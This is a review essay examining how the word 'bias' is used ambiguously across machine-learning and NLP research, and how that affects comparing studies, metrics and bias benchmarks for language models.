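Interactions between data and model can even reverse an effect. Dooley and colleagues tried a method that randomly changes some training labels for the group the model recognizes better. On CelebA, it cut rank disparity from 2.18 to 0.03 for one architecture, but raised it from 2.27 to 5.46 for another and from 1.96 to 4.50 for a third. They report no margins of error, so chance may explain some of the difference. Still, anyone who tested only one of these architectures could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others.

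Despite this problem, a study can still show the effect of a specific change. Wang and Deng found that, with their ordinary objective and 12,000 people, raising the Caucasian share from 40% to 70% widened the gap by about two points. Dooley and colleagues found that some architectures performed more evenly than others on the same photos. If a gap persists in balanced data, unequal numbers can't be its only cause, but other faults in the data might still explain it.

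To support a broader claim, a study must show that the same change has a similar effect under different conditions. It is reasonable to say "the bias came from the data" if correcting the data closes the gap with every learning algorithm that developers might plausibly use. The lender with careless clerks could test this by correcting the late-payment records and retraining several kinds of model. If every model then predicted the same chance of repaying for women and men, the lender could fairly blame the records.

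## How common is the ambiguity, and why has it lasted?

Nobody seems to have counted how often researchers leave it unclear whether "algorithmic bias" means a model's behavior or the cause of that behavior. Several teams have counted related problems, such as how often papers study bias without defining it. Those problems look common, but the numbers depend heavily on which papers each team chose and how strictly it judged them.

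### How many papers define "bias"?

Ghosh and Wilson reviewed ten years of papers from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and the AI conferences FAccT, NeurIPS and AAAI. They screened 727 papers found through keyword searches, though for NeurIPS and AAAI they took only the first 250 results from Google Scholar. They kept 189, mostly about biases tied to people's identities, and checked whether each defined "bias" or a related term such as "fairness". They found no definition in 155 (82%).

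That figure depends on a strict idea of what a definition is. Of the 155 papers, 61 gave examples of biased behavior and the other 94 treated bias purely mathematically. If formulas count as definitions, the share of papers without one falls from 82% to 32%. One of the 94, a study of programs that retrieve images, calculated gender bias from the difference between the numbers of images showing each gender. Ghosh and Wilson object that the formula leaves out why an imbalance would be wrong, but readers can see from it exactly what the researchers measured and that "bias" refers to an output, not a cause. By contrast, one of the 34 verbal definitions that Ghosh and Wilson accepted describes bias as favoring some people in ways that depart from accepted standards, without specifying the standards.

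The audit can't show whether researchers have become better at defining the word, because its counts of recent papers are unreliable. Ghosh and Wilson write in their abstract that 94 of the 155 papers without a definition appeared in the past five years, but in their introduction they give the figure as 74 of 136. Their findings section has no count by year and uses 94 for the number of papers with a purely mathematical approach, so the abstract may apply that number to the wrong group. The introduction's total of 136 conflicts with the 155 they report everywhere else.

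Ghosh and Wilson also found that 151 of the 189 papers (79.9%) studied gender bias, including 58 that studied no other kind. Of those 151 papers, 138 treated gender as binary. Only 57 papers covered race or ethnicity, and 39 covered age. Researchers often said they chose gender because large datasets with gender labels already exist. The audit's evidence about how researchers use "bias" therefore comes mostly from work on gender.

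Two smaller audits reached very different figures. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (Bhandari, 2025) examined 20 papers from 2025 about cultural bias in language technology. Five (25%) lacked a concrete definition of bias, and nine (45%) gave clear reasons for considering the behavior wrong. Bhandari wrote the review for a university class, chose papers for their relevance, and stopped when there were enough to support the analysis. Because the sample is only 20 papers, judging one paper differently would change a result by five percentage points.

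Bhandari also seems to have been more lenient than Ghosh and Wilson. As an example of a well-defined bias, the review quotes a passage about comparing the scores that language models gave to 100 British and 100 Indian job interviews. The passage describes the study's design but not what difference in scores would count as bias. Ghosh and Wilson might have classified the same paper as lacking a definition.

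Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *People's Perceptions Toward Bias and Related Concepts in Large Language Models*, found only two explicit definitions of "bias" or a related term in 15 studies of what people think of language models. One defined "automation bias", people's tendency to rely too much on a chatbot's answers, which is a bias in the people, not the model. The three audits put the share of papers without a definition at 25%, 82% and 87%. This wide range reflects the audits' different samples and rules more than it reflects the field.

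### Papers that worry about one thing and measure another

A paper can define its terms and still leave readers unsure what it is about. To look for this problem, Blodgett and colleagues searched the ACL's online archive for papers available before May 2020 with the keywords "bias" or "fairness". They kept those about social bias in language software and followed citations to find more, which gave them 146 papers, all about written text. They then classified each paper twice, by its motivation and by its technique for measuring or reducing bias.

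| Category | Papers with this motivation | Papers with this kind of technique |
|---|---|---|
| Allocational harms | 30 | 4 |
| Questionable correlations | 47 | 42 |
| Other representational harms | 52 | 43 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Surveys, frameworks and meta-analyses | 20 | 20 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |

A paper can appear in more than one row. The 23 papers with vague or missing motivations are 16% of the total. Blodgett and colleagues also found that 32% of the papers had no apparent normative motivation, meaning no stated concern about right and wrong. Many of those focused on how well a system performed.

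The largest mismatch is in the first row. Thirty papers gave allocational harms, such as unfair hiring, as a reason for their work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Papers on word embeddings were especially likely to mention harms that they did not measure. They would note that a résumé filter might one day use the embeddings, but measure only the associations between words. A reader could wrongly conclude that such a paper had found bias in hiring.

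The third row combines several kinds of behavior, including systems that perform worse for some groups, text that misrepresents how common different groups are, and demeaning language. Blodgett and colleagues combined them because most of these papers were too unclear to sort further. As a result, the table has no separate counts for performance disparities and skewed outputs.

### One word for two disparities

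Li and colleagues did separate them. They began with papers that had "bias" or "fair" in the title and appeared before February 2025 at one of four machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, FAccT, ICML and ICLR). They then followed citations in both directions, which brought in papers from computer-vision conferences. They judged what each paper was about mainly from its problem statement and how it evaluated its results.

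| What the paper addresses | Papers |
|---|---|
| Performance disparity, with a known and labeled attribute | 253 |
| Prediction disparity, with a known and labeled attribute | 246 |
| Prediction disparity, with a known but unlabeled attribute | 8 |
| Prediction disparity, with an unknown attribute | 30 |
| Surveys | 25 |

An attribute is known but unlabeled if, for example, researchers suspect that a model relies on texture but have no texture labels in their data. If the attribute is unknown, the method has to work without information about what the model relies on.

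The two kinds of disparity are about equally common, so the word "bias" in a title gives readers almost no clue about which one a paper addresses. The rows add up to 562, 147 more than the 415 papers, because some papers address both. If no paper appears in more than two rows, 147 papers (35%) address both. Researchers who measure both disparities may understand the difference between them.

Li and colleagues describe the confusion in the literature as "persistent, extensive but under-explored". Their tally doesn't establish that it is extensive, because it records what each paper studied, not whether its language was clear. Their evidence for the confusion is a set of examples. They list three papers for each of five problems, including ambiguous terms and unsuitable metrics, and compare claimed and actual biases in eleven papers. They also kept only papers that fit one of their two definitions,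 so their study can't show how many papers on bias fit neither.

### The meanings of "bias" across AI research

*Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, a much larger audit by Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues, kept the statistical and technical meanings of "bias" that other teams excluded. A search of several databases for "bias" in titles, abstracts and keywords returned 16,464 papers. Removing duplicates, papers not in English and papers from before the 2000s left 14,355, of which 6,520 matched a further search for AI terms.

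There were too many papers to read closely, so Jarrahi and colleagues used topic modeling, in which a program finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same abstracts. The program produced 39 topics. The researchers kept the 24 that appeared consistently in three runs, then dropped six that human coders found incoherent or irrelevant. They sorted the remaining 18 into four themes: algorithmic bias, application-specific bias, data bias, and social and ethical bias.

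Jarrahi and colleagues use "algorithmic bias" as the name of a mainly statistical theme. One topic in that theme is the bias parameters of a neural network, which are numbers adjusted during training, like the weights, and have nothing to do with discrimination. But Jarrahi and colleagues also write that the topic on fairness and discrimination centers on "algorithmic bias", and they place that topic in a different theme, the social and ethical one.

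Their theme names also don't reliably indicate where a bias begins. The algorithmic theme includes work on datasets with too few examples of some classes, and the data theme includes work on search algorithms deliberately designed to favor promising solutions.

Jarrahi and colleagues assigned each paper to the topic that best matched its abstract. The five most common topics accounted for 2,485 papers, or 38% of the total. Only one of the five was about ethical issues, and none was the discrimination topic. This suggests that AI researchers who write about "bias" are often not writing about unfairness to people. For example, one topic concerns the "bias field", a smooth distortion in some MRI scans.

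Although topic modeling can show that a word appears in many settings, it can't show whether any particular author was unclear. The analysis covered only abstracts, so it would have missed a careful definition in the body of a paper. Jarrahi and colleagues acknowledge that some topics may reflect other patterns in the literature rather than different ideas of bias.

### The missing count

None of these audits recorded how often it is unclear whether "algorithmic bias" refers to a system's output or to the origin of the bias. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Systems* (Orphanou, Otterbacher and colleagues, 2021) came closest. It surveyed more than 245 articles and recorded which part of the system each article's authors considered the source of the problem: the input, the output, the algorithmic model, the training data, constraints imposed by third parties, or the user.

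These codes don't fully answer the question, partly because they include "output" as a possible source of bias. Orphanou and colleagues describe the output as a place where someone may detect bias, which makes it a manifestation rather than a source. An article coded "output" might be about a model that produces unequal results for any reason, including faulty data. Blodgett and colleagues also mix the two ideas when they report that nearly all of the 146 papers they reviewed focus on system predictions as potential sources of bias.

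Orphanou and colleagues put their codes in a public online library, so other researchers could count how often each one occurs. Those counts wouldn't show what "algorithmic bias" meant in each article, or whether readers could tell. To find out, someone would have to take a random sample of papers that use the term and mark each use as output, origin, both or unclear. A second person would need to mark the same passages independently to show whether readers disagree.

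Ghosh and Wilson's sample would be a poor place to start measuring how common the ambiguity is, because they excluded research on specific reasons why biases exist. "Algorithmic bias" would be most likely to refer to a source of bias in that research.

The existing audits also overlap, so they do not independently confirm each other. Blodgett and colleagues, Ghosh and Wilson, and Bhandari all drew heavily on papers from the ACL. The first two quote the same 2020 paper on machine translation by Saunders and Byrne, one as an example of missing normative reasoning and the other of a missing definition.

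### Did the word change its meaning?

Li and colleagues offer three explanations for the confusion and develop the historical one most fully. In their account, "bias" originally meant prejudice, and people worried about human decisions that depended on characteristics such as race or sex. When people began using algorithms to help with those decisions, researchers asked whether the algorithms' decisions depended on the same characteristics. Later, as accuracy became an important test of neural networks, unequal accuracy came to count as bias too. Li and colleagues conjecture that the word took on these meanings without anyone clearly separating them.

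They choose two papers as milestones in the history. For prediction disparities, the milestone is *Fairness through awareness* (2012), by Dwork and colleagues. For performance disparities, it is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Buolamwini and Gebru tested three facial-analysis programs and found that all three performed worst on darker-skinned women.

The dates don't fit the rest of the evidence. Li and colleagues themselves cite a 2012 study of how face recognition performs on different demographic groups, so researchers were examining performance disparities in the year of the first milestone, six years before the second.

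If Li and colleagues are describing the history of a word, their order of events could be right, because unequal accuracy may not have counted as "bias" in 2012. But their date of 2018 would still be too late. ProPublica's 2016 article on COMPAS was titled "Machine Bias", and its best-known finding was a gap in false positive rates, which Li and colleagues classify as a performance disparity. Orphanou and colleagues credit the article with a key role in starting the wider public discussion.

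The timeline also starts too late. Friedman and Nissenbaum were already writing about bias in computer systems in 1996. Ghosh and Wilson trace the word back further, to an Old French term for a slant. The word entered English through the game of bowls, in which an unevenly weighted ball rolls along a curve. They suggest that its negative meaning in statistics may have begun with Ronald Fisher, who used it for the gap between an estimate and the true value.

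The word has picked up several meanings, as Li and colleagues say, but probably not in the tidy order they describe. Their account better explains how the ambiguity could have started than why it has lasted. Many words have several meanings and cause little trouble, because people make clear which one they intend.

### Different habits in different fields

Li and colleagues also suggest that researchers bring assumptions about bias from their own specialties. Their best example is a face recognition system that correctly matches photos of Maria and John to their names. Its predictions depend on sex because it gives the name "Maria" only to women. Nobody would want to remove that dependence, so face recognition researchers naturally think of bias as unequal accuracy. Researchers who study shortcuts in learning, by contrast, think of bias as a model's reliance on an irrelevant attribute. Both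 groups publish at the same conferences and use similar words.

Other reviews report that vocabulary varies by discipline. *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records*, a review of sources of bias in medical data, found that medical researchers favor "inherent bias", engineers and computer scientists write of "machine bias", and "algorithmic bias" is more prominent in social science. A search for one term will therefore miss work from other fields. Orphanou and colleagues describe early research on machine learning, data mining and information retrieval as the work of largely separate communities.

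Jarrahi and colleagues found 18 topics that look like specialties with their own ideas of bias, but these findings are weaker support than they appear. Topic modeling groups papers by vocabulary, so it would tend to find separate specialties even if everyone agreed about bias.

Researchers within a single specialty also disagree about what bias means. Blodgett and colleagues found that papers on the same language task, such as machine translation, often relied on substantially different ideas of bias. Among Bhandari's 20 papers, one uses cultural bias to mean that models interpret Western images better than East Asian ones, which is a performance disparity. Another uses it to mean that medical language models recommend Western treatments by default and leave out traditional African remedies. Both papers are by specialists in cultural bias and concern AI systems that favor the West. Working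 in separate fields may explain why researchers start with different meanings, but it doesn't explain why those working on the same problem don't settle on one.

### The same remedy for different problems

The remaining explanation is that researchers use similar methods against both disparities. Some teams try to keep a model from encoding a protected attribute in order to improve accuracy for a minority group, while others do much the same to stop predictions from depending on that attribute. For example, in their papers on "dataset bias", Adeli and colleagues and Ragonesi and colleagues both tried to remove information about an attribute from a model's internal features.

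A reader who looks only at the method could easily confuse two such papers. The evaluation should usually clear up the confusion, which is why Li and colleagues used it to classify papers. Using one name for two problems might also make researchers more likely to try the same remedy on both. Li and colleagues don't give evidence about whether the shared name or the shared remedy came first.

Using the same remedy for both problems sometimes makes sense. When groups have equal base rates, a method that equalizes true and false positive rates also removes any prediction disparity, so researchers who test their models on such data may have little practical reason to distinguish the two problems.

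### Why "algorithmic" stays unclear

All three explanations are about the confusion between performance and prediction disparities. They don't explain why "algorithmic bias" can still mean either an output or an origin.

The ambiguity has probably lasted partly because of grammar. A "hospital infection" could be an infection that a patient has in a hospital or one caught there. "Algorithmic bias" can similarly mean bias in an algorithm's output or bias that originates in the algorithm, and the more common reading may not be the more literal one. *Fuck the Algorithm* observes that people use the term for the general problem of algorithms producing discriminatory results, even though they disagree about what part the algorithms play. It mentions a 2020 philosophical paper by Johnson that connects algorithmic bias with implicit bias and stereotypes but considers only biased datasets. The bias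 Johnson discusses originates in the data, so it is algorithmic bias only in the output sense.

Newcomers then encounter both senses in review articles. Mehrabi and colleagues' survey, which defines algorithmic bias as something the algorithm adds but also calls skewed decisions biased, had 7,820 citations on Google Scholar in October 2025, according to Jarrahi and colleagues. The researchers who cited it have had the chance to pick up both meanings, though the citation count doesn't show how many adopted either.

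Newer reviews repeat the pattern. *Bias in AI systems*, a short review from 2026, defines bias by output, calling a system biased if at least one widely accepted fairness metric shows a disparity. It then divides bias into four families according to how unfairness enters or grows, one of which is "algorithmic or optimization bias". Under this scheme, an algorithm trained on faulty data could count as biased because of its output but not have "algorithmic bias".

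Many researchers also have little reason to settle the question. A team can measure a gap in error rates, reduce it and publish the result without finding out what caused it. If the team calls the gap "algorithmic bias", the term will be correct in the output sense whatever the cause.

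## What goes wrong when studies that share the word are compared?

To compare studies, researchers have to find them, work out what problem each addresses, check how it measured that problem, and rank or combine the results. If "bias" means different things in different studies, any of these steps can go wrong.

### Finding the studies

Keyword searches can miss relevant studies and return irrelevant ones, as the eleven papers whose labels Li and colleagues compared show. Someone who searched them for "dataset bias" to find research on unequal accuracy would get four papers, two of which are about prediction disparities instead. They would miss four others that do address unequal accuracy but call it "racial bias", "gender bias" or "algorithmic bias". Li and colleagues picked these papers to illustrate confusion, so a typical search may do better.

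Irrelevant results take time to screen, but a reviewer can discard them. Gadhoumi and colleagues searched medical and computing databases for combinations of terms such as "algorithm", "bias", "healthcare" and "race/ethnicity". They screened 11,579 records and kept 35 studies. They excluded records for many reasons, including a lack of original data, so we can't tell how much of the screening was due to the ambiguity of "bias".

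Studies that a search misses are a worse problem, because the reviewer never sees them. Gadhoumi and colleagues found nine more candidates through web searches, though vocabulary may not be why these had been missed. A search like theirs could easily miss a paper that reports "unequal sensitivity across racial groups" and never mentions bias.

### Borrowed motivations

Li and colleagues found papers that justify work on one disparity by citing the other. Some papers that try to stop predictions from depending on an attribute open with the uneven accuracy of face recognition, while some that try to even out that accuracy open with evidence that models rely on misleading attributes. In one case the citations are circular, because a paper on classifying facial attributes gives uneven face recognition as its motivation, and papers on uneven face recognition give that paper's subject as their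 motivation.

Other papers cite motivating evidence that is only slightly mismatched with the task they study. Li and colleagues say that papers on face recognition, including *Racial Faces in the Wild*, tend to cite the *Gender Shades* finding that programs misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women more often. But guessing someone's gender is a different task from recognizing who they are. A program could correctly label two women as women and still mistake one for the other. More direct evidence about face recognition was available.

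A poorly chosen motivation doesn't invalidate an experiment, but it can mislead readers who rely on the introduction to learn what the results are about. This might happen with the papers on word embeddings that mention hiring but never measure it.

### Scoring and ranking the remedies

Li and colleagues also cite papers that aimed to make predictions independent of an attribute but judged success by gaps in true and false positive rates. A hypothetical example shows how this mismatch can give the wrong answer.

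A lender has 100 male and 100 female applicants, and 80 of the men and 40 of the women would repay. Its original model approves exactly those people. A developer then applies a method meant to make approval independent of sex. The new model approves 60 men, all of whom would repay, and 60 women, 40 of whom would repay.

| | Gap in approval rates | Gap in true positive rates | Gap in false positive rates |
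|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40 points | 0 | 0 |
| After the method | 0 | 25 points | 33 points |

The method did what its developer intended. But measured by true and false positive rates, it made an unbiased model biased, and changing nothing would have scored better.

Li and colleagues, drawing on Wang and Russakovsky's work on bias amplification, note that these gaps also ignore how strongly the attribute and the outcome were linked in the training data. Nor can the gaps show whether a model's dependence on the attribute has grown or shrunk. If the true positive rate is 90% for men and 70% for women, and a method reverses those figures, the size of the gap is still 20 points.

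The mismatch matters less when base rates are equal, but even then a gap in accuracy can fail to reveal that a model depends on an attribute, as it did in the CelebA experiment.

The same table shows how a ranking could go wrong. Suppose a paper compares the developer's method with one designed to equalize error rates. The choice of measure would largely decide the winner, and a reader who saw only "bias scores" wouldn't know why. Li and colleagues warn about unfair comparisons between methods that address different biases. Their summary of the confusion cites papers with mistaken motivations and unsuitable measures but has no entry for mistaken rankings, so that harm is a reasonable inference from the other two.

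Researchers also make comparison harder by inventing measures to go with their own methods, as Zhao and colleagues did when they introduced bias amplification. Two teams can then pursue the same goal but publish scores that readers can't compare.

### Bias in word embeddings and bias in applications

Research on language software offers stronger evidence, because several teams have applied different "bias" measures to the same models. Much of the early work used the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. For a word w and two lists A and B, such as male and female words, it calculates

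s(w, A, B) = average similarity of w to the words in A − average similarity of w to the words in B.

If "algebra" has an average similarity of 0.5 to the male words and 0.3 to the female words, s is 0.2. WEAT adds up s for one set of words, such as math words, and subtracts the total for another, such as arts words. Researchers usually divide by the standard deviation to get an effect size.

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) counted 34 recent conference papers that used WEAT or its version for sentences. Work on "debiasing" embeddings assumed that a lower score on these tests would make applications fairer, but the researchers knew of no study that had confirmed this.

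To test it, they trained embeddings with the algorithms word2vec and fastText, making some more biased and others less. They used the embeddings in programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to and programs that detect hate speech in English and Spanish. They then compared the WEAT scores, which measure associations between words, with performance disparities, the gaps in the programs' precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) and recall.

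No correlation held across all the tasks and languages. The clearest was a moderate positive one for the pronoun task with word2vec, but it disappeared with fastText. In the hate speech task, even the direction of the disparity depended on the algorithm. Before any adjustment, detectors built on fastText were 10 points more precise for English tweets targeting men than for those targeting women, while detectors built on word2vec were 4 points less precise. (The paper also has its own problem with terms. Its main text defines "predictive parity" as equal precision, but the formula in its appendix requires equal false positive rates.)

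In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) did a similar comparison with 19 newer language models, including BERT and GPT-2. For each measure, they calculated how much a model's scores varied between groups defined by gender, race or religion. If the measures agreed, models with large differences on one would also have large differences on another. The 24 correlations they report for sentiment and toxicity ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and few were significantly positive.

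They suspected that some of the measures were about different things. For instance, one internal measure used pleasant and unpleasant words, while several of the application measures concerned toxic language. When they replaced the internal measure's word lists with toxic and non-toxic words, eight of its nine correlations with toxicity measures rose and the other stayed the same. The largest rise was from 0.21 to 0.91, for gender bias in generated text. That figure is based on only 12 models, because the other seven weren't suitable for generating text. Many of the nine correlations were still not statistically significant.

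Even small choices within one measure can affect its scores. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) tested sentence templates that researchers had considered neutral. They put gendered words into each template and measured the associations with 20 random sets of professions. The templates "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there" use the same words, yet their scores had a slight negative correlation.

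Delobelle and colleagues also compared internal measures with a test in which five language models predicted people's professions from their biographies. Some measures closely tracked the gap in true positive rates and others did not, although five models are too few for a firm conclusion. Delobelle and colleagues describe comparing results from different measures as "difficult, if not outright impossible".

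### Matching what the measures mean

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, come closest to testing mismatched meanings. They noticed that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had compared different stereotypes under the name "gender bias". The WEAT word lists contrasted careers, math and science with family and the arts, while the WinoBias pronoun task tested whether a program associates doctors with "he" and secretaries with "she".

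Katô and Miyao created 45 word embeddings with varying amounts of bias and measured WEAT with the occupations from WinoBias. The correlation between the two measures was between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with between −0.22 and 0.11 for the original WEAT lists.

This dramatic gain may not come only from comparing like with like, because the experiment changed two things at once. Katô and Miyao used the matching word lists to adjust the embeddings as well as to measure them. In the matched condition, they therefore strengthened and weakened the stereotypes that WinoBias tests. In the mismatched condition, they mainly varied other associations, which might have had little effect on WinoBias results whichever list they used to calculate WEAT.

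Matching didn't help everywhere. For hate speech detectors, correlations between the matched WEAT scores and the performance gaps were between −0.23 and 0.33. Katô and Miyao suggest that a hateful word doesn't necessarily make a tweet hateful, so a measure based on single words may miss what the detector does.

### Do newer tests agree?

In *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) ranked a set of more recent language models with several widely used methods and still got disparate rankings.

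*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) ran ten tests of gender bias about occupations on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. Eight tests detected bias. On the other two, the models nearly always gave a neutral answer such as "unknown".

The eight tests did not agree on which models were more biased. Guey and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. W was 0.07, and random rankings would give about 0.12. With so few models, this result rules out strong agreement but not weak agreement.

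Mistral Large is an example of this disagreement. Of the ten models, it had the most male-leaning scores when writing descriptions of people and interpreting pronouns, but the most female-leaning scores when writing reference letters and agreeing or disagreeing with statements about men and women. It favored neither sex when choosing between equally qualified job candidates. A company could therefore advertise the model as neutral in hiring while a critic called it biased, and both would be citing accurate results.

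Some of the disagreement followed a pattern. Models tended to reproduce stereotypes in free writing, but most of them favored women when they had to pick a job candidate. In the hiring test, models favored working-class candidates even more strongly, choosing them in 273 of 278 decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to choose between men and women. That may be the right response, but it left the model without a score to rank.

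Guey and colleagues conclude that the tests probably measure different things. The tests could instead be too unreliable to produce matching rankings, since each had only 12 to 40 questions. To check, the researchers added six weaker models, expecting larger differences between models to make ranking easier. The rankings still differed, but several tests remained unreliable, and the researchers hadn't run the two most reliable tests on the weaker models. Noise could therefore still explain much of the disagreement about rankings. The opposite results from free writing and forced choices are better evidence that the tests measure different things.

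*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used more data, from 53 models and 56 benchmarks (standard tests) of abilities and safety. The correlations between models' rankings on different bias benchmarks were often near or below zero. Rankings for gender and race on the same benchmark were more alike than rankings for gender on different benchmarks, so a benchmark's design affected the rankings more than which group it was about.

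Two of the benchmarks show how far the word can stretch:

- **BBQ** includes a question about Maria and John, who often go to the gym, and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ tracked scores on reasoning benchmarks more closely than scores on other bias benchmarks.
- **DecodingTrust-Fair** asks a model to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year and measures the gap in predictions between groups. A model that knows more about actual incomes may produce a larger gap and so look more biased. Scores on this benchmark tracked knowledge more closely than they tracked other measures of bias.

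Greater ability can therefore make a model look less biased on BBQ and more biased on DecodingTrust-Fair. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

Low correlations don't prove that a benchmark is faulty. Desai and colleagues point out that bias may have several separate parts, and that what counts as bias can depend on the task, the users and the moral standard. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) likewise says that researchers increasingly treat "bias" as a family of measurements that depend on context.

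Measures of bias often disagree, but not always. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) introduced a measure based on models' internal representations. For two of Google's Gemma models, it correlated with a common measure of unequal performance at close to 1. *MIRAGE* (2026) found a moderate correlation of 0.61 between anti-Muslim bias in models' direct answers and in their answers after step-by-step reasoning. In *BiAxisBias* (2026), by contrast, the option a model chose and the reasons it gave pointed in different directions in 34.2% of cases.

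### What medical reviewers could combine

Gadhoumi and colleagues systematically reviewed 35 studies of bias reduction in healthcare algorithms, but did not combine the results into one estimate through a meta-analysis, as medical reviews often do. They report that no study used standard or comparable definitions, criteria or thresholds for judging whether bias had fallen, so direct comparisons between methods are "not possible".

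Instead, they counted each study's conclusion. Thirty studies reported that their method worked, three that it didn't, and two that it had no observable effect. This tally doesn't measure how well the methods worked, because a method that cut a gap from 20 points to 19 would count as a success, as would one that eliminated the gap.

To measure fairness, sixteen of the studies compared accuracy or a related error rate between groups, and eight used calibration. The review gives two counts, nine and eleven, for studies that compared the rates of positive predictions. Its table names nine different studies but lists two of them twice, which probably explains the eleven. The table also has separate entries for "statistical parity" and "demographic parity", which are two names for the same requirement.

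Gadhoumi and colleagues mention that an earlier review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality also reported that results were hard to quantify and to apply more broadly.

The larger review by Liu and colleagues found a similar mixture. Of 435 medical studies that compared groups, 346 used measures of performance, 134 used measures based on rates of positive predictions, and 63 used both. The review gives no overall estimate, but this isn't evidence that pooling failed, because scoping reviews map a field and don't normally combine results. Still, a reviewer who wanted to pool disparities in positive prediction rates would have to leave out most of these studies.

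Neither review attributes these difficulties to the word "bias". Gadhoumi and colleagues ask for more precise terms and complain that most studies used "sex" and "gender" interchangeably, but they say they did not compare methods because the studies lacked shared measures and thresholds. The studies also covered subjects as different as cancer survival, pre-eclampsia and hospital readmission, so even identical measures might not have justified a single estimate.

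### Three results with no average

Suppose three invented studies each report "gender bias":

- A face-recognition program is 95% accurate for men and 85% accurate for women, a gap of 10 points.
- A lender approves 60% of men and 50% of women, also a gap of 10 points.
- In a set of word embeddings, business words are closer to male words than to female words, with an association score of 0.10.

Averaging 10, 10 and 0.10 gives 6.7, a number with no unit. It isn't a percentage of people, because the third study didn't involve any. Multiplying the association score by 100 would make the three numbers match, but the score would still measure similarity between words, not a rate of errors or refusals.

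Putting the results on a common statistical scale doesn't solve the problem either. If a researcher expressed each score in standard deviations from the mean for similar programs, the average would show how unusual the three programs were on their separate tests, but not how much any of them harmed women.

The accuracy gap and the approval gap use the same unit, but averaging them can hide changes in both. Suppose 60 of the lender's 100 male applicants and 50 of its 100 female applicants would repay, and it approves exactly those people. Its approval gap is 10 points and its accuracy gap is zero, for an average of 5. The lender then equalizes its approval rates by refusing 10 men who would have repaid. The approval gap falls to zero, but accuracy drops to 90% for men and stays at 100% for women, so the accuracy gap rises to 10 points. The average is still 5, even though the lender now wrongly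 refuses ten applicants, all of them men.

### Is the word to blame?

Few people would think of combining these three results if the studies had called them an "accuracy gap", an "approval gap" and an "association score". The numbers would be just as incompatible under those names.

Differences in data and methods can prevent a comparison even when researchers agree on the terms. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an internal measure of gender bias that had correlated strongly with bias in applications when both were calculated on the same dataset. The new study changed only the data, calculating the internal measure on WinoBias instead, and the correlation vanished, with an r² of 0.025 (an r² of 1 would mean that one measure predicted the other perfectly). The two nearly identical sentence templates that Delobelle and colleagues tested are another example of this problem.

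Differences in data, tasks and measures are therefore probably the main reason that researchers can't combine results. Vocabulary matters more earlier, when researchers decide which papers to read, cite or compare. It may also contribute to those differences, because a team that thinks of "bias" as one thing has less reason to check whether a borrowed measure suits its problem. But researchers may instead have adopted one broad word because they were already studying many loosely related problems.

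The evidence is stronger for some harms than for others. Li and colleagues document examples of mismatched motivations and unsuitable measures. Experiments by several teams show that measures with the same label can give conflicting results. It is plausible that ambiguity has also led researchers to overlook relevant studies, rank methods unfairly or choose the wrong remedy, but these claims rest mostly on inference.

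None of these studies isolates the effect of the word. Cao and colleagues, and Katô and Miyao, changed what the measures captured and did not test different names for them. A direct test would give readers the same abstracts in two versions, one using "gender bias" throughout and one naming each disparity, and ask them which results they could compare.

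## What would make studies of bias comparable?

Some researchers want to standardize the vocabulary of bias, and others want papers to explain each claim of bias more fully. A few would stop using the word for certain systems, though there is also a case for leaving its meaning loose. Each proposal rests more on argument than on evidence.

### Fix the vocabulary

Li and colleagues end their review by advising researchers to specify which type of bias they address, take their motivation from work on the same type, and avoid coining new terms for biases that already have names. Anyone who needs a new definition should explain how it differs from the old ones.

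Citing matching work is reasonable advice, but the advice against new terms fits poorly with Li and colleagues' own "Type I Bias" and "Type II Bias". Statisticians have long used "Type I error" for a false positive and "Type II error" for a false negative, and the two pairs of terms don't correspond. Among applicants who would have repaid, the lender in the opening example refused 30% of the women and 10% of the men. Each of those refusals is a Type II error, but the gap between 30% and 10% is Type I Bias.

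Li and colleagues recommend their numbered terms because they are "unequivocally defined", but a reader who hasn't seen the definitions can't tell what the numerals mean. "Performance disparity" and "prediction disparity", which Li and colleagues also use, would make a better shared vocabulary because they are nearly self-explanatory.

Even these plainer names don't specify a metric, since a performance disparity could be a gap in accuracy or in any of a dozen other measures. Naming the metric doesn't always identify the type of disparity either, because Li and colleagues list two metrics as suitable for both types. One of these compares the distribution of a model's scores in each group. Li and colleagues' two definitions also apply only to models, so they provide no term for an imbalance in a dataset.

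### State the standard, the harm and the victims

Danks and London advise researchers to specify the standard and consider the source. Blodgett and colleagues want papers to state why a behavior is harmful, in what ways and to whom. Following either recommendation means adding information, not swapping one label for another.

Blodgett and colleagues give an example of a paper without such a statement. Its motivation was that language software should not discriminate against anyone based on demographic attributes, but this doesn't specify what counts as discrimination. Software that understands one dialect less accurately than another might be discriminatory under one definition but not under another.

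They also ask researchers to treat representational harms as harmful in their own right. Papers on word embeddings would then not need to mention hiring harms they don't measure.

Ghosh and Wilson found that most papers on bias still gave no verbal definition, which may mean that researchers mostly haven't taken this kind of advice. But their sample included papers from before Blodgett and colleagues published their advice in 2020, so it can't show whether the advice changed anything.

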